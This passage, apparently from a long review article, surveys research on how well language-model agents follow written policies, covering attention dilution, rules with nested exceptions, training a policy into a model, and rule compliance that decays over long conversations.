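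A further experiment isolated the effect of the reminder sentence by adding it to otherwise identical prompts with one to five rules. The reminder raised the share of answers that obeyed every rule by only 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but with about ten prompts per condition, a loss of 20 points is only two answers. A general reminder is a much weaker remedy than the headline result suggests. Repeating the full text of the relevant rules, as Epstein and colleagues did, has better support.

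### How attention weighs a rule

Researchers often explain position and length effects by attention. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each attention step works as follows:

1. The model computes three shorter lists from each token's numbers, called the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token and of the current token itself. A close match gives a high score.
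3. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
4. It averages the values according to these shares, and uses the result to update the current token's representation.

For current token *i* and earlier token *j*, with queries *q* and keys *k* of length *d*, the score *z* and the share *w* are

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad\quad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{t \le i} e^{z_{it}}}$$

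Since the shares must add up to 1, every extra token takes something from the others. This is attention dilution. Suppose that one token of the expense rule scores Δ points higher than each of *N* competing tokens. Its share is then

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N}$$

| Lead of the rule's token | 1,000 competitors | 10,000 competitors | 50,000 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 23% | 6% |
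| 11.9 | 99% | 94% | 75% |

With a lead of 8, the token's share falls from 75% to 6% as the number of competing tokens grows from 1,000 to 50,000. Keeping the share at 75% would require increasing the lead by ln 50, or about 3.9. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves for the general case that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the length.

The same formula shows why similar rules may do more harm than irrelevant text. If a token from the rule on travel expenses scores as high as the one from the correct rule, it takes as much attention as 2,981 ordinary competitors. With 1,000 ordinary competitors, adding that one token cuts the correct token's share of attention from 75% to 43%.

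The calculation exaggerates the problem in several ways. A rule contains more than one token, and if 20 of its tokens each had a lead of 8, together they would still receive 54% of the attention among 50,000 other tokens. A real model also has dozens of layers, each with many attention heads that compute separate scores in parallel, and one head that picks out the rule may be enough. A model trained on long texts can learn to give relevant tokens a larger lead. Most tokens in a chapter about parking probably score far below those that resemble an expense rule. Even a small share of attention may be enough, since later layers can amplify the information it carries.

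Dilution also can't explain position effects by itself, because the formula contains no positions. One likely source is causal masking, which prevents each token from attending to later ones, so only the first tokens are visible to all the others. *FocuSFT* (2026) explains that models learn to use these first tokens as attention sinks, which absorb attention when nothing else is strongly relevant. A high share of attention at the start of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model is using the rules there. Position encodings, which mark each token's position, can also make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Training then determines how strongly a model favours early or recent text.

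### What researchers have measured

*FocuSFT* measured attention directly in a sample agent conversation of 4,096 tokens. A model with standard fine-tuning gave 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context, and most of the rest went to the sink. A modified training method raised the content's share to 41.4%. This confirms that training can change how a model distributes attention over the same text, but one conversation is a small sample.

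*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) measures how widely models spread their attention on texts longer than those they trained on. In one model, the average entropy of attention rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, equivalent to spreading attention equally over about 85 and 1,180 tokens. The model became less selective, because the spread grew 14-fold while the text grew only 8-fold.

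The researchers then multiplied the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, which enlarges every difference between attention scores. In the worked example, a similar adjustment would raise the lead from 8 to about 12.5 and the share among 50,000 competitors from 6% to 85%. In the real model, it removed about half of the added entropy and largely restored the ability to find hidden items at 32,000 tokens. Because the researchers changed the attention scores and left the text alone, this result is much stronger evidence of a causal role than a correlation would be. However, the experiment tested finding items in texts longer than those the model was trained on, and following a handbook within the training length may be different.

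*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also cites the spreading of attention as the cause of failures to find documents in collections of up to a million tokens. It examines the same kind of scaling, along with a method that shortlists documents and excludes the rest from attention. Opening only the relevant section of a handbook has a similar effect.

Zeng and colleagues made the closest measurement for rules. They estimated each rule's influence on Llama 3 8B's answers from how sensitive the output was to small changes in the rule's tokens. Putting the hardest rules first gave the rules as a whole more influence. The two kinds of rules that lost influence in this order, compared with the others, were also the two that the model followed less often. Zeng and colleagues call this influence "attention", but it is not the share that softmax computes. The link between influence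 and compliance is also only a correlation, and a model that is about to obey a rule would probably be more sensitive to it whatever the cause.

Other papers use attention as an explanation without measuring it. IFScale infers attention limits from the order of the errors. Mittal suggests that the reminder gives the rule more attention just before the answer begins, which is plausible but untested.

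*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that compliance with written rules approaches zero as the context grows without limit. The proof depends entirely on the assumption that the probability of acting on a written instruction never rises as the context grows, and approaches zero in the same limit. This assumption doesn't specify how fast compliance falls or whether the loss is noticeable at 50,000 tokens.

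Their experiment does not test the assumption either, because it never varies the context length. It compares four ways of running one security audit. In one, StateGate, a program checks the agent's output files before letting the next stage begin. Only this version found the hidden flaw. Another version converted 25,232 files into readable code but analysed 19 of them. Checking each stage from outside could prevent that kind of omission, whether the agent overlooked the instruction, forgot it or stopped early for some other reason.

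## Rules that depend on other rules

The rule that expenses over $5,000 need a manager's approval has one condition, so an agent can apply it by checking the amount. Handbooks usually go on to add exceptions, definitions and special limits. Rule depth is the number of nested conditions that an agent must work through to learn what a rule demands. Suppose a handbook has these clauses:

- Section 12.1: Expenses over $5,000 need a manager's approval.
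- Section 12.2: For approved suppliers, the limit in 12.1 is $10,000.
- Section 4.3: A supplier whose contract has expired does not count as approved.

A supplier on the company's approved list sends an invoice for $5,600, but its contract ended last month. The correct action depends on which clauses the handbook contains.

| Depth | Clauses | Facts the agent needs | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
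| 1 | 12.1 | Amount | Ask a manager |
| 2 | 12.1 and 12.2 | Amount, supplier's status | Pay |
| 3 | 12.1, 12.2 and 4.3 | Amount, supplier's status, contract's end date, today's date | Ask a manager |

With all three clauses in force, an agent that overlooks 4.3 will pay without authority. An agent that reads only 12.1 will ask a manager, which is correct only by luck. A test that checks the final action would count this as a success.

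The clauses also differ in how easy they are to find. Section 12.2 has a cross-reference to another passage, but nothing in section 12 points to 4.3. Real rules often depend on each other across documents. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) sorts regulatory questions into four levels of complexity. Questions at the lowest level need 1.3 rules on average, and those at the highest need 6.1.

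The measured depth depends on how finely someone divides the rules, as *HOLogicBench* (2026) notes for its own tests on reimbursement and legal rules. If the company automatically removed expired suppliers from its list, section 4.3 would be unnecessary and the depth would fall to two, even though every decision would stay the same.

Even a capable agent can misapply a rule that depends on only two conditions. Liu and colleagues describe a τ-bench conversation in which a customer wanted an earlier return flight and a second checked bag. The airline's policy sets the number of free bags by membership level and cabin, and as a silver member in economy, the customer was entitled to two. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, looked up both facts and changed the flights correctly, but then charged the customer for the second bag.

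### Policies with adjustable depth

To find out what makes a policy hard to follow, Liu and colleagues built CC-Gen, a program that writes artificial policies and matching tasks. Their paper appeared in October 2025 and at the ACL conference in 2026. Each generated policy describes some databases, the tools for searching them and several types of task. The agent looks up the records a user asks about, then calculates and submits the values the task requires, called arguments. One argument might be the larger of a record's value and 48, and another might depend on whether the value passes a threshold. The records have names such as "profile-2-3", so a model can't rely on what it knows about real businesses. The agent succeeds only if every action and argument is correct.

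CC-Gen distinguishes four kinds of complexity:

- Environmental complexity is the number of databases.
- Task-level complexity is the number of task types in the policy and of arguments in each task, which rise together.
- Workflow complexity is the depth of the nested if-else conditions behind an argument.
- Query complexity comes from special demands in the user's request.

The number of databases hardly mattered. Qwen-3-8B solved 91% of tasks with three and 88% with ten. Liu and colleagues varied the user requests at random and tested five models on 12 combinations of arguments and depth. The table gives the success rates of the two strongest models.

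| Model | Depth | 3 arguments | 5 arguments | 8 arguments | 12 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 1 | 83% | 82% | 75% | 71% |
| | 2 | 79% | 62% | 47% | 25% |
| | 3 | 68% | 53% | 42% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 84% | 75% | 71% | 47% |
| | 2 | 58% | 35% | 13% | 3% |
| | 3 | 64% | 6% | 8% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that depth lowers scores much more sharply than the number of arguments does. This is true per step, since adding one level of depth usually lowered scores more than adding several arguments. But with only three arguments, going from depth one to three lowered Qwen-3-32B's score by 15 points, about the same as the 12 points it lost going from three to twelve arguments at depth one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the extra arguments lowered the score more than the extra depth did. Scores collapsed when both depth and the number of arguments were high.

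A likely reason is that each level of depth applies to every argument. Multiplying the number of arguments by the depth gives a rough count of the steps behind one submission. With 12 arguments, increasing the depth from one to three adds 24 steps, while increasing the arguments from three to twelve at depth one adds only nine. This count predicts Qwen-3-32B's results quite well. The model scored 75% to 83% with up to 8 steps, 62% to 71% with 9 to 12, 47% to 53% with 15 or 16, and 11% with 36. In the two settings with 24 steps, it scored 42% at the greater depth and 25% at the lesser. Depth may therefore hurt mainly because it multiplies the steps, not because nesting is especially confusing.

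Individual cells in the table are unreliable, because each comes from one run. With three arguments at depth one, Qwen-3-8B scored 92% in preliminary tests but 62% in the main experiment at nominally the same setting. With 12 arguments at depth two, it scored 2% in the preliminary tests and 13% in the main experiment. But the downward trend appears in all five models and is too large to be due to chance.

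Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and Qwen-3-32B from early 2025, so the zero in the corner of the table is not a limit on what models can do in December 2026.

### Current models on real rules

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 240 problems based on real rules, including tax and procurement rules and the documentation of the database program PostgreSQL. The facts of each case were spread over several files. The researchers mapped the rules needed for each problem as a graph and measured depth as the length of the longest chain of dependencies. A judge model marked each answer as right or wrong and graded the reasoning, and a wrong answer scored zero.

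The average score fell from 62.3 for chains of at most one link to 26.4 for chains of five or more. It also fell from 76.5 for problems with up to three rules to 23.6 for problems with at least 14. Problems with longer chains tend to have more rules, so these figures cannot show whether chain length or the number of rules lowered the scores. Differences between subjects make the cause even harder to identify, as the results for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, show.

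| Subject | Mean depth | Mean number of rules | Score of GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 3.67 | 12.2 | 85.9 |
| Games | 1.82 | 5.6 | 72.0 |
| Software policy | 2.78 | 7.7 | 59.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.55 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| Procurement | 2.43 | 8.7 | 26.9 |
| PostgreSQL | 4.10 | 13.9 | 25.5 |

Tax has the second-deepest rules but the highest score, so depth alone is a poor predictor of difficulty across subjects. The model may know tax rules from training, or tax problems may state their facts more clearly.

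RuleTrek also separates finding rules from applying them. In one version of the test, the agent searches the original documents, and in another it receives the correct rules and their dependencies. Providing the rules raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average only from 55.3 to 60.4. The small gain is surprising because Yuan and colleagues attribute 55% of that model's failures in the search version to choosing the wrong rules. Many of those problems were probably hard enough that the model would have failed even with the right rules. In one game problem, a weaker model found the rule about a protective ward but did not account for the ward having already been used up, and every later step was wrong.

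#### Tax, tariffs and insurance

In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) gave models a tax statute of about 6,100 tokens and asked for the tax owed in short cases. An answer had to be within a dollar of the reference. On a subset of 35 hard cases, the best result was 44.4%, by OpenAI's o3. The statute is the same in every case, so its length cannot explain why some cases are harder than others.

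Newer models seem to do much better, but their results depend heavily on how the test is scored. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine tests of this kind. One of them, a set of 96 tax cases, used a scoring program that deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Three inexpensive recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, passed 8 or 9 of the cases with the original program and 87 to 91 with a corrected one. This test accepts answers within about 10% of the correct amount, so the result is not comparable with the 44.4%.

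In another tax test, the mistake was in the reference answers. A form tells the taxpayer to enter zero if a subtraction gives zero or less, and the program that computed the answers left this condition out. Correcting the program changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 80% to 87%, and the other two models' scores rose to about 74%. Test designers evidently miss nested conditions too, which is a reason to be cautious about any reported failure on complicated rules.

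Xiao and Cai also showed how one error can spread through a chain of rules. They asked the same three models how much of a bankrupt couple's property creditors could take. Each solved all 69 cases from the rules alone. When the researchers supplied intermediate amounts from the original test, some of which were wrong, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved only 50.

Models handle exceptions to exceptions especially poorly. In *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), models had to turn legal provisions into trees of rules and exceptions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 out of 1 when a provision had one layer of exceptions and 0.07 when the exceptions had their own exceptions. Models often got the outline of the tree right but attached conditions to the wrong words. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested chains of exceptions in insurance wording and other rules. Models correctly answered all 43 simpler questions about English-language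 requirements but failed on some of the chains. A more detailed prompt removed some wrong refusals but introduced 20 wrong approvals. In a repeat of the test in April 2026, most of the specific failures had disappeared, although the model name was the same.

Customs tariffs have similar exclusions, such as a heading that covers certain machines except those listed under another heading. *HSCodeComp* (2025) tests whether agents can find the right tariff code for a product. Supplying the written decision rules did not improve the open-source agents' performance, so the final test omitted the rules. An agent that misapplies exclusions may gain little from being given the rules.

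#### ComplexConstraints

Surge AI's ComplexConstraints tests rules that depend on one another within a single prompt. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria in total. A judge model checks the criteria, and the scores are strict pass rates. In Surge AI's example of a conditional rule, a customer whose balance is below a certain amount gets an automatic refund unless their fraud score is too high. Another prompt asks for a restaurant schedule that satisfies 18 constraints on languages, days off, religious restrictions and minimum staffing.

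Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in June 2026, at 40.4%. By November, Surge AI's leaderboard had GPT-6 Astra at 70.8%, Gemini 4 Argon at 70.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 70.1%. Prompts have 21 criteria on average, so if errors are independent, the best model's failure rate per criterion fell from about 4.3% to 1.6%.

The test puts everything the model needs in one message and gives it no tools. It does not hold depth or the number of rules constant, and the leaderboard has no separate scores for conditional rules. Gemini 4 Argon scored 70.3% on this test and 36.6% on HANDBOOK.md, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.2% and 47.7%. The two models rank in opposite order on the two tests, which suggests that handling entangled constraints is only part of what an agent needs to follow a handbook.

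Professional work with rules that depend on other rules remains much harder. In Surge AI's DAYJOB: Tax, agents work on 50 tax assignments using 1,789 client files. The best model passed 10.8% of attempts in November, although the assignments also require investigating the files and noticing issues the client overlooked.

### Training a policy into the model

Liu and colleagues propose training the model on the policy until the prompt no longer has to include the text, only an identifier such as "Policy-1356X". The simplest method is fine-tuning on examples of correctly completed tasks, but random examples rarely cover all the branches of a complicated rule. The researchers therefore had a language model sort the policy's statements into four categories and generate training data suited to each.

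| Category | Example from an airline policy | Main training data |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Refunds take 5 to 7 business days | Paraphrases, questions and answers |
| Behavioural | Get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking | Model conversations that show the behaviour |
| Simple conditional | Cancel a trip only if no part of it has been flown | Questions on each branch, simulated cases |
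| Complex conditional | Free bags by membership level and cabin | Many simulated cases that require working through the conditions |

The simulated cases make up most of the data. A policy with five tasks of five arguments each can produce up to 125,000 of them. The model first trains on all this data as ordinary text, then on completed tasks. The next table shows success rates on policies with five tasks after training on 30,000 completed tasks.

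| Model | Depth | Policy in the prompt, no training | Fine-tuning only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

The paper's headline gains for Qwen-3-32B, up to 41% and 22%, are percentage points over fine-tuning alone. The gain was 41 points with only 1,000 completed tasks at depth one (from 3% to 44%) and 22 points with 10,000 at depth three (from 17% to 39%). The trained Qwen-3-32B still did slightly worse than the untrained model with the policy in its prompt. It did better, at 58%, when the completed tasks included the model's own reasoning instead of reasoning written by the researchers.

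The method shortens prompts by up to 97.3% for the most complex policies. On τ-bench's shop tasks, it shortened the input by 35%, and the success rate rose from 27.0% to 28.7%. That is an increase from 31 to 33 tasks out of 115, which could easily be chance.

#### When the policy changes

Companies often revise their policies, and training a model on one policy makes it much harder for the model to follow a revised one. With a completely new policy in the prompt, the untrained Qwen-3-32B succeeded in 53% of tasks and the trained one in 5%. When the prompt changed only parts of the learned policy, the trained model succeeded in 25%. After fine-tuning alone, the model failed every task in both tests.

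The model had apparently learned to carry out one policy but become worse at reading others, even though its score on a general test of instruction following hardly changed. It also got worse at answering questions about the policy as the number of examples of completed tasks increased, scoring 59 out of 100 with 1,000 examples and 13 with 30,000. The untrained model scored 76 when given the text. A company that raised its approval limit from $5,000 to $6,000 therefore could not rely on a note in the prompt, and might have to generate new data and retrain the model.

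*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. It also tests policies whose conditions change while their names stay the same, and its method did better on these than the other training methods it compared. Mehta and colleagues instead trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 prompts with many kinds of entangled rules. The share of criteria the model met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and it improved on two other tests. Training on many sets of rules seems safer for a company whose policy changes, because the model still reads the current version. But nobody has compared the two kinds of training on the same handbook.

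### Is length a stand-in for complexity?

Longer policies could be harder to follow simply because they contain more exceptions and cross-references. These effects are hard to separate in CC-Gen's policies because deeper rules take more text. If every condition has two branches, a rule of depth one needs one condition and two outcomes, while a rule of depth three needs seven conditions and eight outcomes. The text therefore grows much faster than the number of conditions an agent has to check in any one case, which rises only from one to three. Some of the loss that Liu and colleagues attribute to depth may come from length.

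Real laws don't follow such a neat pattern. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) counted the articles and internal cross-references in three of them.

| Law | Articles | Cross-references | Cross-references per article | Conditional branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 113 | 69 | 0.61 | 696 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 99 | 79 | 0.80 | 592 |
| South Korea's data protection law | 76 | 85 | 1.12 | 952 |

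The law with the fewest articles has the most cross-references and conditional branches. Three laws by different legislators are a small sample, and a single company's handbook may well become more complex as it grows. But page count is an unreliable measure of complexity for comparing different documents.

Depth also matters when the amount of text stays about the same. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) used artificial logic problems with fewer than 15 premises. Accuracy fell from 58% on problems that needed up to 7 steps to 17% on those that needed 13 or more. The Prolog experiment described earlier found that proof depth and text length had separate effects of similar size. Decisions can be hard even when the text is short. In Dou and colleagues' housing-law questions, the hard cases came with an average of 588 tokens of law, compared with 2,219 for the whole set.

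The number of exceptions and cross-references doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) measured how strongly five language models' verdicts depended on the rules in 20 regulatory fields, and found no significant link with either count. With so few fields, it could have missed a moderate effect. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) had language models turn legal articles into formal decision models. More cross-references to other laws made the decision models of legal outcomes 39% less similar to the correct versions, but had practically no effect on those of legal requirements. Longer sentences made both worse.

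A better experiment would vary depth and length independently to separate their effects. The policy would come in shallow and deep versions of equal length, each tested with and without added rules that never apply. The cases, such as the $5,600 invoice, and their correct answers would stay the same throughout.

The researchers could also rewrite nested rules as tables. The airline's baggage rule, for example, would become nine lines, one for each combination of membership level and cabin. For more complicated rules, this makes the policy longer but less nested. If agents followed the longer version better, a company would do well to spell out its exceptions case by case.

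## Keeping a rule over many turns and steps

An agent can follow the expense rule at ten in the morning by asking a manager about a $5,600 invoice, then pay a similar invoice at four in the afternoon without asking anyone. Persistence is the ability to keep obeying a rule after reading it once, whether at a later turn of a conversation, at a later tool call or in a later part of a long answer. The term applies only while the text of the rule is still in the context, not after a summary has replaced it.

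Long sessions produce more violations for two reasons. Violations accumulate, so an agent with a 99% chance of obeying a rule at each turn has about a 60% chance of obeying it for 50 turns. Compliance can also decay, for instance from 99% at turn 1 to 80% at turn 50. Distinguishing decay from accumulation requires scores for each turn, because a single score for the whole session combines the two effects.

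### Conversations of up to 50 turns

Multi-IF, an early test from 2024, had only three turns. According to Kutomanov, the second and third turns each added a requirement, and the earlier requirements still applied. All 14 models did worse with every turn, and OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. But the number of rules also grew with every turn, so the decline may have little to do with how long the models had to keep following a rule.

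*SEQUOR* separates the two better. It has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a simulated user asks a series of everyday questions. The rules come from real chat logs and concern style, language, format and length. The researchers tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and counted a turn as correct only if the answer followed every rule in force.

Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last with one rule, and by 38% with three rules given at the start. The paper's abstract gives a drop of "more than 11%" for one rule, but that figure seems to be for Gemini, the best model, rather than the average.

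The largest drop, 63%, came when the user gave one rule at the start and added two more later. Having more rules explains part of the drop. But even with all three in force, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had three rules from the start. This is surprising, because the user had stated the added rules more recently. One possible reason is that the conversation already contained many answers that did not follow the added rules.

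In another version, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its initial level after each replacement, even at turn 41. A model can evidently follow a rule it has just received even late in a long conversation, so the time since the user stated the rule must matter. But accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start of the conversation, which suggests that the longer history also reduces accuracy somewhat.

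When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, so the rule may have been missing from some models' input. This can't explain every decline, because accuracy also fell by 27% in a version where the active rules were always within the last 15 turns. The judge model also wrongly failed about 12% of compliant answers in validation. At that rate, it could fail about 31% of perfect answers when three rules apply. These errors lower the scores but should not make them fall over time.

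Newer models seem to be better at following a single rule throughout a conversation. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models on conversations with one standing rule. At turn 12, six of them scored between 88% and 100%, about the same as at turn 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54%, but it scored only 64% at turn 3, so most of its failures were not due to the length of the conversation. In longer conversations with rules about numbers, format and logic, the other six models obeyed 94% of the time at turn 12, 96% at turn 30 and 90% at turn 50.

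At turn 50, compliance with the number rules was only 79%. All five failures involved counting something within the answer, which is hard for models at any turn. Zhu and Yuan's figures also need some caution because their tables are inconsistent. GPT-5.4 mini scores 98.4% overall, but its scores for the five kinds of rule average 89%.

### Requirements and prohibitions

Some kinds of rules may last longer than others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, an agent helped investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it opened a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, and the user then kept asking it to continue. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

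The trials had three arms. In the first, Gamage added no text. In the second, the agent also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totalling about 10,000 tokens. In the third, it instead received descriptions of 20 monitoring tools unrelated to cloud operations. The table shows compliance for two models in the arm without added text, with each figure based on 30 trials.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
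|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100% | 93% | 100% | 47% | 40% | 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
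| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation goes on, but keep following requirements. This would be a serious problem for companies because many security rules are prohibitions, such as never revealing a password. A company that checked only for the incident number would see perfect compliance even while the agent broke other rules.

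The table supports a narrower conclusion. Compliance with the ban on bullet points collapsed in both models, and compliance with the ban on code blocks fell by nearly half in Mistral. Compliance with the other prohibitions held up well. Qwen broke one of the three requirements most of the time, even at turn 5. The bullet rule is also partly a requirement, because the policy file says to use numbered lists instead.

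Gamage reports results for individual rules from only four models. The third, Nemotron 120B, also had trouble with bullet points, but its results went up and down between turns. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, did not decline, and Gamage could not establish why. Its only violations were two uses of bullet points in 363 trials. All eight rules concern formatting, so Gamage's results don't show whether a rule against revealing passwords would decay in the same way.

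Other experiments suggest the opposite, that models keep following bans better than requirements. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, gave models a rule at the start of conversations of 10, 25 or 50 turns. In one test, Gemma 2 27B's compliance with style rules, all of them requirements, fell from 84% after 10 turns to 2% after 50. Its compliance with security and alignment rules, most of which ban a word or a letter, fell only from 65% to 58%. Avni Mittal's reminder experiments showed the same pattern within single answers, as models followed bans on words but broke rules about the end of the answer. The requirement Qwen followed least in Gamage's trials was also about the end of the answer.

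Whether a rule is a requirement or a prohibition is therefore a poor guide to how long a model will follow it. How strongly the rule conflicts with what the model would otherwise write may matter more. Bullet points and code blocks come naturally in a long incident report, while few reports need the word "however". By this reasoning, an agent is most likely to break the rule against paying before a manager replies when the rest of the task pushes it towards paying.

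### Earlier answers as examples

Gamage suggests attention dilution as the cause but did not measure attention, and acknowledges that the agent may instead be copying its own earlier answers without consulting the policy. An agent that has begun ten answers with "STATUS:" has ten examples of the correct form in its context. Obeying a ban leaves no such example, while breaking it once leaves an example of the wrong form.

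Robinette and colleagues tested this directly by building conversations from ready-made questions and answers, then editing the answers so that all of them obeyed the rule or all of them broke it. A third version left the answers unedited. All four models, from the Gemma and Llama families, followed the rule best when the earlier answers had obeyed it, and much worse when they had broken it. The gap widened as conversations got longer, although even the longest averaged under 5,000 tokens.

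The two smaller models followed the pattern even when the conversation never stated the rule. The larger models depended more on the rule being stated. All four did best when the earlier answers followed the rule and every user message repeated it. These are older models, and the largest has 70 billion parameters, so the balance between the pattern and the stated rule may differ in newer ones. Still, the experiment shows that early violations can cause later ones, which would make a decline like Mistral's steeper than distance from the policy file alone would.

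### Steps or tokens

In ordinary use, an agent that takes more steps also accumulates more text. Gamage tried to separate the two effects with a statistical analysis of 4,004 trials, and found that the number of tokens in the context predicted failures and that adding the turn number did not improve the prediction.

The experimental arms fit this conclusion poorly. At turn 5, adding 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet rule from 73% to 50%. From turn 10 on, Mistral did no worse with the descriptions than without them. In the third arm, which Gamage ran only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the monitoring tools took up slightly more text than the cloud tools but reproduced only 38% of their effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama. The content of the added text therefore mattered more than its length. Cloud tools are relevant to repairing a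 web application, so they may distract the agent as Chroma's near-miss sentences did.

Shubhra Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the number of steps causes failure and the length of the context does not. Nine models, mostly from 2024, carried out chains of 2 to 32 dependent steps. Three of the tasks were updating account balances, tracking a variable through a series of assignments, and editing a short string of characters. Each came in three versions:

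- In the natural version, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history.
- In the compressed version, it had the same number of turns but saw only recent history and a record of the current state.
- In the padded version, it received all the instructions in one prompt. Despite the name, this version contained no filler text.

Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 in the natural version, 0.40 in the padded version and 0.69 in the compressed version. The model therefore got worse fastest when it had the least history to read. Shubhra Mittal infers that long context is not the cause, and warns companies against cutting an agent's history to save money.

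The warning is sensible, but the inference is too strong. Cutting the history also removes useful information, so it can do harm even if length is also harmful. Showing that length does not matter would require adding irrelevant text while keeping the steps the same, and none of the three versions did this.

In the fourth task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every trial with four steps, 87% with eight and 13% with sixteen. Most of this decline could come from accumulation, because one wrong link ruins the result. As with strict pass rates, if *H* steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *r*, they all succeed with probability *r<sup>H</sup>*. In long chains from all the tasks, average accuracy per step also fell, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But a step that starts from a wrong balance is likely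 to go wrong too, so this is not clear evidence that the models became less reliable.

The paper's forecasts for longer tasks are unreliable. Shubhra Mittal reports an average *r* of 0.61 and predicts 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100, but with that *r* the formula gives about 2% for 8 steps and practically zero for 100.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things.

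| | Gamage | Shubhra Mittal |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | One report obeys eight formatting rules | The final result of a chain of steps is correct |
| Effect of an early mistake | It may serve as a bad example | It usually makes the result wrong |
| Text added with the steps unchanged | About 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions | None |
| Text removed | None | Older history, in the compressed version |

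An agent's work with a policy can resemble the tasks in either study. A ban on bullet points applies separately to each answer, but a monthly spending limit for each supplier depends on every earlier payment, so one mistake in the running total can make all later decisions wrong. Shubhra Mittal also found that in 21% of trials the model at some point produced a reply that did not fit the required format, which resembles breaking a standing rule. This became more common in longer chains.

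To test whether compliance depends on the total amount of text or the number of steps, researchers could have an agent read one policy and then process either 10 or 40 invoices. They could pad the records in some 10-invoice sessions to match the token count of the 40-invoice sessions. The last invoice and the rules for it would be the same in every run. If compliance on that invoice depended on the total text, the padded 10-invoice sessions and the 40-invoice sessions would score alike. If it depended on steps, the 40-invoice sessions would score lower. In half of the runs, the researchers could replace the agent's earlier actions with correct ones to measure how much of the decline comes from its own mistakes. Gamage proposes a similar replacement of the earlier history as future work.

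### Rules that must last through one long answer

A model can also stop following a rule partway through a single answer. For example, an agent that must name a source in every section of a 60-page report still has to follow that rule tens of thousands of tokens after it starts writing.

In LongGenBench, an early test of this ability described by Kutomanov, models had to write answers of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens and meet requirements tied to particular places in them. Models began to depart noticeably from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of the requested parts but met 24% of these requirements. At 32,000 tokens, it wrote only 66% of the parts. About 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition.

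He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, tested how consistently models produce long answers by giving each model the same request five times and comparing the lengths. One request was for a story in 100 sections, with a target of roughly 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, in about seven sections, and its lengths varied by about a third of that average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176 words in two sections almost every time.

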